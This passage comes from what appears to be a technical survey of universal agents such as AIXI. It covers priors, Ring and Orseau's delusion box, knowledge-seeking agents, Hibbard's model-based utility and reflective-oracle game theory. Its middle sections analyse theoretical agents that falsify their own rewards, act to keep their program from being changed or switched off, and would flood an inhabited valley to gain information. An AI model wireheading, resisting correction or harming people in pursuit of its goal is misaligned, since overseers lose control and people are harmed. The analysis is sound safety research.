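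Leike and Hutter therefore call AIXI a relative theory of intelligence. *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2023) repeats this criticism and adds that an agent's own perception of success may not match reality. *The Wrong Razor* (2026) generalises the criticism with a result about finite sets of hypotheses. Any prior that gives each hypothesis some weight lies within a factor of two of a simplicity prior for some code. For example, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 are close to those of codewords of 1 and 3 bits, which are 0.5 and 0.125. Swapping the original weights simply swaps the codewords. A preference for short descriptions therefore excludes almost nothing until the description language is fixed. The paper proposes preferring the weakest correct hypothesis instead of the shortest. Its proof of optimality also depends on choices made in advance, because it assumes that future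 demands on the agent grow in a particular symmetric way, and part of it holds only for a fixed representation.

Nobody has found a principled way to choose the universal machine. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to rank universal machines by how easily they simulate one another, and proved that the ranking he sought does not exist. Another proposal is to accept only machines that can translate to and from an agreed reference machine with a short program. Leike and Hutter reply that this moves the problem to the choice of reference machine. The test may also be too weak, because a machine with a dogmatic prior might pass it. By their figures, such a machine with ε = 0.01 needs at most 7 extra bits to run the reference machine's programs. The program that translates in the other direction is also short if the prior enforces a simple policy, such as "do nothing".

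Genewein and colleagues concede that the choice of machine may matter in practice. They suggest training a system on as much material from interesting sources as possible, so that its starting beliefs count for less. This should work for ordinary bias, such as the bias towards Poor in the example, if the data include cases in which someone took B. It would not remove a dogmatic prior, because the hellish environment assigns the same probabilities as ξ to every percept the agent receives while it obeys, including any record of others who disobeyed and came to no harm. It differs only in punishing the agent's own first departure. The defence of AIXI therefore still depends on someone being able to recognise and avoid a bad prior, and the theory does not define what makes a prior bad.

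## The delusion box and knowledge-seeking agents (2011–2014)

The failures described so far come from AIXI's beliefs and its reluctance to test them. The proofs assume that the reward signal is sound and that nothing can happen to the agent's program. But a physical agent can tamper with its own sensors, and other things can damage or reprogram the computer that runs it. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau added both possibilities to Hutter's framework and compared four universal agents. They argued that three of them would falsify their own inputs, and that the fourth, whose goal is knowledge, would not.

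### How the delusion box works

Ring and Orseau divide the environment into an inner environment, which represents the outside world, and a delusion box, which sits between that world and the agent's sensors. The box runs a program that turns each observation into another one. Each of the agent's actions has two parts, an ordinary action for the inner environment and a program for the box. At first the program passes everything on unchanged. The agent can replace it with one that shows a sunny field whatever the weather, or with one that overwrites only the reward. The inner environment has no access to the box's program, so it can't respond to the deception.

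The box stands for any way an agent might get a high score that its designers did not intend. A robot rewarded for moving forward without hitting anything will soon learn to drive in circles, and a more capable one might reprogram the hardware that delivers the reward. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) describes the box as a formal version of wireheading. The word comes from a 1954 experiment in which rats neglected food to activate a wire connected to their brains' pleasure centres.

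All four agents plan as AIXI does. They differ in their utility function, which scores each history and replaces reward in the equation, and in how much weight they give to future scores.

| Agent | What it scores | Which steps count |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximising | The reward in the latest percept | The next *m* steps, equally |
| Goal-seeking | 1 when its observations show that it has reached the goal, at most once | All steps, with half the weight for each step of delay |
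| Prediction-seeking | 1 for each observation it predicts correctly | The next *m* steps, equally |
| Knowledge-seeking | The prior weight of all environments that still fit the history, with a minus sign | One step in the distant future |

AIXI is a reward-maximising agent with the universal prior. The knowledge-seeking agent gets its best score by ruling out as many environments as possible.

### What each agent does with the box

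The reward-maximising agent can program the box to show a reward of 1, the maximum, at every step. Let *p* be the probability it assigns to the box's existence, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects if the box exists but it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least *p*. Not using it is worth at most $p\bar r+(1-p)$, even if the agent would receive perfect reward in a world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, when

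$$p>p\bar r+(1-p),\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

The agent needs to be more than two-thirds sure that the box exists if the average reward outside is 0.5, and about 91% sure if it is 0.9. Some confidence short of certainty is enough as long as the reward outside is below the maximum of 1, at which the agent would have nothing to gain.

The goal-seeking agent judges success by its observations, so it can program the box to display the ones it needs. Suppose that three particular observations in a row count as success, and that reaching the goal without the box takes ten steps. Each step of delay halves the value of success, so using the box is worth at least *p*/8 and reaching the goal without it is worth at most 1/1024. The agent uses the box once *p* exceeds 1/128.

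The prediction-seeking agent does best in a world that never surprises it. The reasoning behind Solomonoff's error bound implies that it needs fewer mistakes to conclude that it is in some environment with a delusion box than to learn which one, because all such environments have more combined prior weight than any one of them. Once it assigns most of its probability to environments with a box, it programs the box to output a predictable sequence and makes no more mistakes.

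The knowledge-seeking agent gains nothing from such a sequence. It chose the program and knows what the box will display, so the display can at most rule out environments that have no box. To rule out any others, the agent has to observe the inner environment. Ring and Orseau conclude that it will not use the box consistently, though it might still try the box to find out how it works. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2013 interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Orseau explained that an agent can fake rewards but cannot put new knowledge into its environment, because it already knows whatever it would put there. He thought knowledge might be the only non-trivial goal with this property, but was not certain.

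Aslanides built a small version of the reward maximiser's choice into AIXIjs. One tile of a grid lets the agent alter its own sensors so that every later percept contains a reward of about $10^{16}$, the largest integer JavaScript can safely handle. The ordinary dispenser gives a reward of 100. The agent starts by searching for the dispenser, but heads straight for the tile once it comes within the agent's planning horizon of six steps. Afterwards every action is equally rewarding and the agent does nothing useful. The agent evidently knew in advance what the tile would do, so the demonstration illustrates the choice but doesn't show how an agent would discover the opportunity.

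### Why the reward maximiser becomes a survival agent

With the box alone, an agent risks nothing by deluding itself. Ring and Orseau then placed the agent's program inside the inner environment, which can read and overwrite that program. An infinitely fast computer outside the environment runs whatever program is stored there. The agent can propose changes to its own program, but the environment determines which program runs next. This makes the agent mortal, in the sense that the environment can replace its program with one that no longer pursues its goal.

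For comparison, they define a survival agent, which scores 1 at each step where its program is still the original and 0 otherwise. They argue that the reward maximiser comes to act the same way, and show this for a special case with only two possible programs, the original and a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and makes the box output 0. The original can forge its reward and still see everything else that happens in the world, including its true reward.

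An intact agent that knows its environment sets the delusion box to give a reward of 1. If the environment replaces the agent's program with the simpleton, the reward falls to 0. The reward is therefore 1 exactly when the program is intact, so it matches the survival agent's score. Both agents also look equally far ahead, so they choose the same actions. The designers' original task no longer affects the choice, and the agent pays attention to the outside world only because something there might change its program.

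A survival agent benefits from understanding its surroundings because this helps it avoid dangers, but it may stop exploring too soon. Ring and Orseau describe an environment that deletes the agent's program for one step whenever the agent takes action 0, and then restores it. After enough deletions, the agent never takes action 0 again, so it would not notice if the action became harmless.

The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents face a harder choice than the reward maximiser, which can falsify its reward and keep the rest of its percept. They have to replace their observations, which stops them from seeing threats. A goal-seeking agent might first look for somewhere safe and then use the box for as long as it needs. Ring and Orseau suggest it could make itself safe by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. If pursuing its real goal looks less dangerous, it may do that instead.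 A prediction-seeking agent that watches for threats has to observe an unpredictable world, so it makes prediction errors.

The knowledge-seeking agent also has to protect its program, because it can't learn anything once the environment has replaced that program. Ring and Orseau expect this threat to make the agent more timid. But survival alone doesn't achieve its goal, since an agent could keep its program intact forever and still learn nothing new. They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the most suitable design for artificial general intelligence.

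Hibbard remarks that these arguments "are not complete proofs though they are written formally", and Ring and Orseau label them "statements" and "arguments" instead of theorems and proofs. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored enough to be confident that the box exists, but Orseau had earlier shown that AIXI may stop exploring before then. Their claims about the knowledge-seeking agent and the survival agent concern agents that already know the environment, and they expect learning agents to end up behaving similarly. The match between reward and survival covers only the special case with two programs.

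The inequality for the reward maximiser is more secure. As Hibbard points out, it does not depend on how the agent computes its probabilities, so a better universal prior would not remove the incentive. But it requires the agent to value the reward it observes and be able to control what it observes. Later arguments about wireheading concern when a real system would meet these conditions.

### Square, Shannon and information gain

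Orseau (2011) developed the fourth agent, the knowledge-seeking agent, in a separate paper, *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*. He argued that AIXI is not fully autonomous because a teacher has to define its rewards, whereas the knowledge-seeking agent needs no teacher. He placed the new agent halfway between Solomonoff's predictor, which takes no actions, and AIXI.

There are three versions, which score a percept *e* differently. As before, ξ is the agent's combined forecast and *w* its current weights on the environments. *H* is Shannon entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty, which is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain outcome.

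$$u_{\text{Square}}=-\xi(e)\qquad u_{\text{Shannon}}=-\log_2\xi(e)\qquad u_{\text{KL}}=H(w)-H(w\mid e)$$

The Square and Shannon agents prefer percepts to which they assigned a low probability, and Aslanides groups them as entropy-seeking agents. Their scores are similar for common percepts, but a percept with a probability of one in a thousand gives the Shannon agent about 10 bits, and the Shannon score has no upper limit. The third agent, KL-KSA, scores information gain, which is the reduction in its uncertainty about which environment it is in. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter built it for environments that involve chance in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments* (2013). According to *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017), the agents are named after the form of their expected scores: a sum of squared probabilities for Square, Shannon entropy for Shannon,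 and an average Kullback–Leibler divergence for KL-KSA. The general idea of seeking information gain is older, and *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) traces it to work by Storck and colleagues in 1995.

One equation relates the Shannon agent's expected score to that of KL-KSA:

$$H(\xi)=\sum_\nu w(\nu)\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu\,\|\,\xi)+\sum_\nu w(\nu)\,H(\nu)$$

The left side is the Shannon agent's expected score. The first sum on the right is the expected information gain. The second is noise, the uncertainty that would remain even if the agent knew the environment.

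Suppose an agent gives two hypotheses a weight of 0.5 each and can toss a coin that is fair under both. Heads and tails each have probability 0.5, so either result earns the Shannon agent $-\log_2 0.5 = 1$ bit. Neither result changes the weights, so the information gain is zero. Now suppose the agent can run a test for which one hypothesis predicts a green light and the other a red one. Each colour has probability 0.5, so the Shannon agent again earns 1 bit. This result leaves one hypothesis with all the weight, which reduces uncertainty from 1 bit to 0, so the information gain is also 1 bit.

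| Next observation | Square | Shannon | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin that is fair under both hypotheses | −0.5 | 1 bit | 0 |
| Test that settles which hypothesis is true | −0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Test that is right 90% of the time | −0.5 | 1 bit | 0.53 bits |
| The conclusive test, repeated | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The Square and Shannon agents can't distinguish the first three observations. Over a hundred steps, the Shannon agent can collect 100 bits from the coin but only 1 bit in total from repeating the conclusive test, so it has no reason to stop tossing the coin.

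Orseau acknowledged this defect in the MIRI interview, saying that the 2011 agent might watch a detuned television for ever and that one could well regard this as self-delusion. Ring and Orseau's argument covers only deterministic worlds, in which no environment produces true noise, so it does not rule out that an agent that would never forge its own observations could still spend its life watching static.

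### What Orseau and colleagues proved

In deterministic worlds the noise term is zero, so the Shannon agent also maximises information gain. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, report that the entropy-seeking and information-seeking agents are both strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of deterministic computable environments. Optimality here is measured against each agent's own goal, so it concerns the knowledge still available, not reward. Aslanides cites a similar result for KL-KSA in environments that involve chance.

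Orseau and colleagues also proved that KL-KSA learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take, a guarantee AIXI lacks. AIXI can keep getting reward from a familiar routine forever, but a knowledge-seeking agent can't keep learning from one, because Solomonoff's bound limits the total prediction error left to correct while the agent follows the routine. Once it has no more to learn there, only untried actions have value to it. The agent also doesn't need to balance exploration against reward, because exploring is its goal.

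Orseau and colleagues report that KL-KSA avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. It does so because a trap would stop it from collecting more information. In the example with Poor and Rich, where action B leads to a trap in Poor, AIXI with its original weights never tries B. KL-KSA tries B on the first step, despite estimating an 80% chance of falling into the trap, because the result reveals which environment it is in, an expected gain of about 0.72 bits. Nothing else in that small world is left to learn, so the agent loses no information by being trapped. In a richer world, the same agent would have a reason to postpone B until it had learned what it could elsewhere.

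The universal prior creates another difficulty because its probabilities can add up to less than 1. Leike and Hutter describe two equally likely environments. Action α gives a different percept in each, with probability 0.1, while action β gives the same percept in both, with probability 0.5. If no percept arrives, the interaction ends. An entropy-seeking agent that uses the raw probabilities values α at 0.43 bits and β at 0.5, so it prefers β, even though only α can reveal which environment it is in. If it rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, it values α at 1 bit and β at 0.

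Leike and Hutter also show that a knowledge-seeking agent with a finite lifetime is computable in the limit if it accepts any policy within a small margin of the best. The same relaxation makes AIXI computable in the limit. Some later reward-seeking agents also use information gain, including BayesExp, which starts exploring whenever the expected gain exceeds a threshold that shrinks over time, and Inq, designed by Cohen and colleagues. *QKSA* (Sarkar, Al-Ars and colleagues, 2021) extends KL-KSA to quantum environments.

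### The AIXIjs experiments

Aslanides compared the three knowledge-seeking agents on the ten-by-ten grid from his Thompson sampling tests. The grid is a maze with one dispenser, which pays out 75% of the time. Each agent looked six steps ahead and typically simulated 600 possible futures before each move. He ran each agent 50 times for 200 steps and measured the percentage of reachable tiles it visited.

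He gave the agents two kinds of prior knowledge. In the location model, an agent is uncertain only about which tile holds the single dispenser. In the tile model, each tile may independently be empty, a wall or a dispenser, so finding one dispenser provides no information about the other tiles.

| Agent | Location model: tiles visited | Tile model: tiles visited |
|---|---|---|
| KL-KSA | 77.2% (±20.6) | 98.8% (±0.9) |
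| Square | 66.2% (±27.4) | 86.9% (±7.8) |
| Shannon | 65.9% (±29.6) | 72.7% (±10.0) |

The figures in brackets are one standard deviation. With the tile model, KL-KSA had visited more than 90% of the maze after 100 steps. It also scored highest with the location model, but the spread there is large and part of its lead was accidental. When KL-KSA finds the dispenser, it has nothing left to learn, so every action has zero value and it wanders at random, reaching some new tiles. The Square and Shannon agents stay on the dispenser because its irregular payouts are the only remaining randomness in the maze.

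The Shannon agent probably did poorly with the tile model because the planner works badly with scores that have no upper limit. Aslanides suggests that the agent kept seeking less and less likely events. The Square agent avoided this problem because its score is bounded.

In a separate test, Aslanides placed a source of random percepts next to the starting tile. The percepts came from such a large set that each was less likely than anything the agent expected to see elsewhere. The Square and Shannon agents stopped exploring and watched the noise, while KL-KSA ignored it and explored normally.

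Aslanides was also puzzled that, with the location model, the Square and Shannon agents collected far more reward than the Bayesian agent that was trying to maximise it. He had expected the reward maximiser's performance to be an upper limit for any agent with the same prior. The Square and Shannon agents were drawn to randomness, and the maze's only source of randomness was also its only source of reward. More than tripling the reward maximiser's simulated futures, to 2,000, made little difference. He considered a bug implausible and left the question open.

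The theory does not guarantee that upper limit, because Bayes-optimality concerns the average over all possible dispenser positions, whereas every run used the same maze. A planner that looks six steps ahead also only approximates a Bayes-optimal agent. The experiments confirm that noise distracts entropy-seeking agents, but they don't establish how the underlying theories rank by reward.

### A knowledge-seeking agent in the real world

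Ring and Orseau recommend the knowledge-seeking agent because it is interested in every part of its environment. But its utility function depends only on its own uncertainty, so it values a person only as a source of observations, and an injury to that person matters only if it changes what the agent can find out.

Suppose a knowledge-seeking agent could settle six yes-or-no questions by watching an inhabited valley and ten others by flooding it, and considers both answers to each question equally likely. If it values everything it knows at some distant step, it watches the valley first and then floods it, gaining 16 bits in total. It has a reason to delay the flood, because it can learn from watching first, but no reason to avoid it. It would also resist being switched off or having its program altered, since either would end its learning.

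Orseau expected the 2013 agent to move between sources of information instead of concentrating on one for too long. This makes it a better investigator, but may also lead the agent to experiment on more of the world.

The agent is also hard to use. Hibbard objects that its utility function is very specialised, whereas designers need to prevent self-delusion in agents that pursue many different human purposes. A knowledge-seeking agent can learn everything about how to cure a disease and still have no reason to cure a patient. Its owner could withhold a book until it had done some work, but the book would then act as a reward. The agent might find it easier to take the book than to earn it, and would have no reason to continue working after reading it. Orseau presents the agent's independence from a teacher as an advantage, but it also leaves the agent without a way to receive instructions.

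### Hibbard's model-based utility functions

Hibbard's own proposal keeps the agent's task but changes how the agent judges success. Ring and Orseau's reward-maximising and goal-seeking agents compute their score from their observations. Hibbard's agent first uses its observations and actions to infer a model of the world, then computes its score from the state of things in that model. He compares this to his concern for his dogs. Although they are out of sight, he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he would avoid anything that prevented him from knowing how they really were.

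The agent spends a training period learning about its environment, then adopts the single program that best explains its history as its model, with a preference for short programs. Its designers can't refer to parts of the model before it exists, so they write a specification, such as "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise", and the agent searches its model for something that matches.

In one of Hibbard's two examples, the world contains an on/off switch that takes a random position every fourth step and otherwise doesn't change. The agent scores 1 whenever its last guess matches the switch's present position. If it watches the switch, it is right on three steps out of four and half the time on the fourth, for an average of 0.875. It can also make its sensor display anything it likes. An agent that scored its guesses against the sensor's display would make the sensor repeat them and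 score 1 every time. Hibbard's agent scores its guesses against the switch's position in its model of the world. If it blinds itself, it can only guess at random, and its average falls to 0.5, so it keeps watching.

In the other example, the agent has to match a variable that it never observes directly, so it must infer the value from two variables that it does observe. At each step, the world has a 1% chance of departing from its usual pattern, so old observations gradually become less useful. The agent again does better with accurate observations, and Hibbard proves that it will not tamper with them.

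Both examples depend on the world being partly unpredictable. Hibbard notes that in a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model needs no further observations. It would then neither gain nor lose by using the delusion box. He also acknowledges that he has two examples and no theorem about a broad class of agents.

The specification is a more serious limitation, because the designers must already know enough about the world to describe something the agent will find in its model. If nothing matches, or several things do, the agent may fail or have to keep learning in search of a match. Hibbard accepts that the method can't work in arbitrary environments but expects it to work for machines in the physical world, where people can make valid assumptions. The model may also be wrong, because coincidences in the training data can suggest a connection that does not exist, and no known algorithm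 finds the most probable program in every case. Even a correct match only directs the agent to the right part of the world, so an agent that wants John Smith to be healthy might still confine him to a hospital for life.

Hibbard also proved that such an agent would not rewrite its utility function to make self-delusion attractive, because it judges every proposed change by its present utility function. The proof assumes a constant discount rate and an agent that changes itself only for a strict improvement. It also assumes that the environment can neither read nor write the agent's program, so it does not cover Ring and Orseau's agents, which were mortal because their environment had that access.

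## Several universal agents in one environment (2015–2025)

The theorems showing that AIXI's predictions will improve all assume that the true environment is among its hypotheses. An environment that contains a second AIXI is not among them, because no program can compute what the second agent does. AIXI might still predict the other agent well, but these theorems give no reason to expect it.

Weaker agents have the same difficulty. With programs of up to 20 bits, Hutter's cut-down AIXI*tl* runs about a million times longer at each step than any hypothesis it considers, so neither of two such agents is on the other's list of hypotheses. Adding AIXI to the list doesn't help, because the best agent for the longer list is a new, more powerful one that isn't on it. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) remark in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that a Bayesian agent usually has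 to be more powerful than its environment. The list can't include every possible policy either, because there are uncountably many and no prior can give each a positive weight.

### Kalai and Lehrer's theorem

Game theorists faced this problem before AIXI existed. They call agents "players", policies "strategies" and rewards "payoffs". A set of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if no player can gain by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. In an epsilon-Nash equilibrium, no player can gain more than a small amount ε by doing so. The definition does not explain how players who do not initially know one another's strategies would reach an equilibrium.

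*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) offers an explanation of how equilibrium can arise in games that the same players repeat forever. Each player knows its own payoffs, starts with beliefs about its opponents' strategies, updates them by Bayes's rule and maximises its expected payoff. If every player's prior contains a grain of truth, meaning that it gives positive weight to the strategies its opponents actually use, the players learn to predict future play and their behaviour approaches a Nash equilibrium.

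The reasoning resembles Solomonoff's. A prior weight of 1/1000 on the opponents' true strategies limits the total prediction error to about 10 bits, however long the game lasts, so the error per round must shrink. Players who predict one another accurately and respond optimally are close to an equilibrium. Their predictions need to be accurate only for the course the game actually takes, so a player may stay wrong forever about how an opponent would react to a move nobody makes.

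A small example is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. Each player receives 0.75 if both cooperate and 0.25 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 1 and the other player receives 0. Each strategy on a short list cooperates until a set round, or until the opponent defects, and then defects for ever. One of these strategies has no set round and defects only after the opponent does.

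Whichever of these strategies a player believes it may face, its best response is also on the list. The player cooperates until it considers the opponent likely enough to defect soon, and then defects first. The list therefore contains a grain of truth. It loses this property if we add tit for tat, which cooperates once and then copies the opponent's last move. Against tit for tat, a player can do better by returning to cooperation after a defection, but the best way to do so depends on the player's beliefs and may not be on the list.

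The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best responses for an agent who believes the other agents' strategies come from that same class. For two decades, theorists had only small examples of such classes and several proofs that the condition is hard to meet.

### Why rational players may fail to predict each other

The best-known of these proofs uses matching pennies. Two people, A and B, each turn a penny to heads or tails every day. A wins if the pennies match, and B wins if they differ. If the prize is always a dollar, the only equilibrium is for both to choose heads or tails with equal probability. *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2012; first appeared in 2001) replaces the dollar with snacks. A wins an ice cream cone for two heads and a milk shake for two tails, while B wins a coke or a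 bag of chips, depending on who played heads. Neither player knows how much the other likes each prize.

Suppose at first that both players care only about today's prize. After ten days, A notices that B has been alternating and expects tails, so A plays tails with certainty. If B predicts well, B foresees this and plays heads, so A's prediction is wrong. If both players choose with certainty, they can't both predict correctly, so at least one must intend to randomise.

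A rational player randomises only if both actions have exactly the same expected value. If B expects A to play heads with probability 0.127, B's tastes must satisfy the equation

$$0.127\,u(\text{buy cone})+0.873\,u(\text{eat chips})=0.127\,u(\text{drink coke})+0.873\,u(\text{buy shake})$$

where *u* is how much B values each outcome. B's prediction depends only on B's initial beliefs and the first ten days of play, so B could have reached only finitely many predictions by then. Each gives one such equation. If B's tastes come at random from a continuous range, the probability that they satisfy any of these equations exactly is zero. On any given day, then, at least one player is predicting badly.

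Foster and Young extend the argument to players who care about the future and to every rule for learning from observed actions, Bayesian or not. Their theorem covers two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss and every equilibrium requires both players to mix all their actions. If small random amounts are added to the payoffs once, before play starts, then with probability 1 at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play never settles near an equilibrium. An outside observer might not notice this failure, because the long-run frequencies of play can still approach those of the equilibrium. This happens under a simple learning rule in which each player assumes that the opponent will keep playing each action as often as in the past, although neither player ever predicts well.

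John Nachbar had earlier found a related conflict in Bayesian learning. Suppose each player believes that the other tosses the same biased coin every day, and tries to learn the bias. The two actions almost never have exactly equal value, so each player picks heads with certainty on some days and tails on others. Neither behaves like a biased coin, so neither player's prior gives any weight to the opponent's actual strategy. Nachbar argued that in such games it is hard to find any plausible family of beliefs that includes the players' own best responses.

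### Reflective oracles

If two players' programs each try to predict the other by running it, neither ever finishes. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) found a way around this regress. They wanted a foundation for game theory that treats other players as an ordinary part of an agent's environment, like rocks or clouds, instead of listing them separately.

Their reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that programs can consult. The programs may also toss coins, so their output can be random. A query consists of a program, an input and a threshold *p*. The oracle must answer yes if the program outputs 1 on that input with probability above *p*, and no if the probability is below *p*. The program in the query may itself consult the oracle.

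This seems to lead to a contradiction. Let L be a program that queries the oracle about whether L outputs 1 with probability above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answers yes, L never outputs 1, so the answer is wrong. If it always answers no, L always outputs 1, so that answer is wrong too.

The solution is to let the oracle answer at random when the program's probability exactly equals the threshold. If the oracle answers yes with probability *q*, L outputs 1 with probability 1 − *q*.

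| Chance that the oracle answers yes | Chance that L outputs 1 | Answer the rule requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Always no |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | Always no |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Any, including a random one |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | Always yes |
| 0 | 1 | Always yes |

Only the middle row is consistent, so every reflective oracle answers this query with a fair coin toss. The answer gives L no information it could use to contradict the oracle.

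The oracle also handles programs that can run for ever. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs for ever. The oracle must answer yes for thresholds below 0.3 and no for thresholds above 0.5. Under the stricter of two definitions in use, its answers change from yes to no at a single point in between, perhaps 0.4. Ten queries, each halving the remaining range, locate this point to within a thousandth. If a program uses this point as the probability of a 1, its forecasts for 0 and 1 add up to exactly 1, without the missing probability that made AIXI's forecast a semimeasure.

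Fallenstein and colleagues proved that reflective oracles exist, but their proof gave no way to construct one. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein found a procedure that produces one in the limit. At stage *k*, it assigns provisional answers to the first *k* queries, rounded to multiples of $2^{-k}$, and checks them by running the programs for *k* steps. If it can extend the answers consistently to the next stage, it continues; otherwise it goes back and revises them. It returns to each stage only finitely often, so every answer eventually settles, although nobody can tell when it has.

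Reflective oracles therefore cannot solve the halting problem. If they could, a program could use the solution to work out the oracle's answer about itself and then do the opposite without any randomness, which would bring back the contradiction.

### A class that contains its own best players

Given one fixed reflective oracle, a strategy is reflective-oracle-computable if a program can follow it with the oracle's help. The class of these strategies includes every ordinary computable strategy, so it again contains tit for tat. The class solves the grain of truth problem if it also contains the strategy of a Bayesian player with beliefs about the strategies in the class.

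Such a player first needs a forecast that averages over the whole class. An ordinary program cannot calculate this forecast reliably, because some programs on the list never finish. The oracle always fills in their missing probabilities in the same way, so a program that queries it can make the forecast.

The player then has to choose the action with the higher expected value. A program can estimate both values as accurately as it likes, but if they are equal it may keep calculating for ever without finding out. Near-ties of this kind are the reason that AIXI is not even computable in the limit. With an oracle, the player can write a program that outputs 1 with probability

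$$\tfrac12\bigl[V(\alpha)-V(\beta)+1\bigr]$$

and ask whether this exceeds one half. If action α is worth 0.7 and β is worth 0.6, the probability is 0.55, so the oracle answers yes and the player takes α. If the values are equal, the probability is exactly one half and the oracle may answer at random, but then both actions are equally good.

The Bayes-optimal player is therefore another program that consults the oracle. It is already on the list, so other players' priors give it positive weight. Leike and colleagues proved this for priors of the same general kind as AIXI's. The players are Bayes-optimal agents, but they differ from AIXI in their class of hypotheses, which is chosen so that agents of equal power can reason about one another.

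Ties also explain randomised play. Suppose two such players know that they are playing one round of matching pennies and know each other's programs. If the oracle's answers made player 1 favour heads, player 2, who wins when the pennies differ, would do better with tails. The oracle would have to direct player 2 to tails, but then tails would be better for player 1 too, contradicting the oracle's original answers. The only consistent answers make both players choose by a fair coin toss, which is the game's equilibrium. Leike and colleagues proved that in any computable game, including one that lasts for ever, players who know the game and one another's strategies have strategies in the class that are best responses to one another.

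### How the class avoids the impossibility results

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, explain why the earlier impossibility results don't rule this class out. Nachbar had shown that, in a wide range of repeated games, no class of strategies can have four properties together:

- The players learn to predict one another.
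- Simple changes to a strategy, such as renaming the actions, give another strategy in the class.
- For every random strategy, the class has a deterministic one that only takes actions to which the random one gives more than some fixed probability.
- Every player always has a nearly best response in the class.

The reflective class lacks the third property. It contains a strategy that, at step *t*, asks the oracle about the *t*-th program on the list and does the opposite of what the answer indicates, so no deterministic strategy can imitate it at every step.

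Foster and Young's theorem requires payoffs from a continuous range, whereas the payoffs here must be computable. Wyeth and colleagues add that there is more than one way for the oracle to fill in the probabilities of programs that never finish. This freedom can shift the players' forecasts enough to make two actions exactly equal in value. Both results can be true, because a payoff drawn at random from a continuous range is incomputable with probability 1. Foster and Young's players fail for almost all payoffs, and the payoffs for which the reflective players succeed are among the exceptions. How much this matters depends on whether real payoffs are more like computable numbers or random ones, which no measurement is precise enough to determine.

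### When the players do not know the game

A grain of truth ensures that players learn to predict what they observe, but not that they explore. Leike and colleagues show this with two Bayes-optimal agents that play matching pennies without knowing the game, or even that another player exists. The winner gets a reward of 1 and the loser gets 0. Agent 1 wins when the pennies match.

Each agent has a dogmatic prior, which predicts permanent punishment for leaving a particular policy. Agent 1's policy is to repeat the sequence heads, heads, tails forever, and agent 2's is to play heads every time. The pennies match in two rounds out of three, so agent 1's average reward is 2/3 and agent 2's is 1/3.

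Either agent could win every round against the other's fixed pattern, agent 1 by always playing heads and agent 2 by repeating tails, tails, heads. But even a reward of 1/3 is much better than the punishment each expects for departing from its pattern, so both keep to their patterns indefinitely. The result is far from an equilibrium, because agent 2 could triple its reward. Both priors give positive weight to the true environment, and both agents predict their own rewards more and more accurately.

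Thompson samplers escape this situation because they regularly act on a randomly drawn hypothesis. The main theorem of the 2016 paper applies to agents that are asymptotically optimal on average and whose policies are reflective-oracle-computable. For any ε above zero, the probability that a given agent is playing within ε of its best response approaches 1. Thompson samplers with suitable priors meet both conditions.

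The proof is short because the game and the other agents together form a single environment for each agent, and that environment belongs to the class the agent is learning about. The earlier result about Thompson sampling by one agent therefore applies to every agent at once. Their strategies are then all nearly best responses to one another, which makes them an epsilon-Nash equilibrium.

The theorem has the usual weakness of asymptotic optimality, which measures an agent only against what it can still achieve. If two Thompson samplers destroy the only bridge off their island, they can still converge to an equilibrium, but only of the game that remains on the island. The agents may also remain wrong about situations they never reach. Leike and colleagues consider this unavoidable, because an agent cannot learn about parts of an unknown game without visiting them.

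### What the later proofs added

The 2016 paper also stated that, by Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, Bayesian players who know the game converge to an equilibrium, but it did not prove that the reflective class satisfies the theorem's conditions. Wyeth and colleagues proved that it does. They constructed a single strategy that represents complete uncertainty about the class: for each strategy in the class, it gives every sequence of moves at least some fixed fraction of the probability that the strategy gives it.

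The construction has to work even if the prior weights add up to less than 1, as AIXI's do. The program that makes the combined forecast then needs its own final probabilities, after the oracle has filled in the missing probability. It gets them by querying the oracle about its own output.

If every player uses this forecast for its opponents and responds optimally, then for any ε the players eventually behave almost as they would in some ε-Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. This requires no artificial exploration. In matching pennies, players who care mostly about the present round eventually choose heads and tails with nearly equal probability. Leike and colleagues had said that each player must also know that the others are Bayesian, but Wyeth and colleagues found this unnecessary.

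This result differs from the failure of the two dogmatic agents because the players here know the game. A player that knows the payoffs of matching pennies knows that tossing a fair coin wins half the time against any opponent, so it would not settle for agent 2's average of 1/3, whatever it believed about its opponent.

For unknown games, Wyeth and colleagues extend the oracles to any finite number of actions and percepts; the earlier proofs used only two symbols. They also find that Thompson sampling needs a more restricted prior than the 2016 paper suggested. The weights must add up to exactly 1, and a program must be able to calculate them to any desired accuracy. A numbered list of programs with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on meets these conditions. The weights $2^{-K(\nu)}$ in AIXI's prior do not, and Wyeth and colleagues could not find a way to make Thompson sampling work with them.

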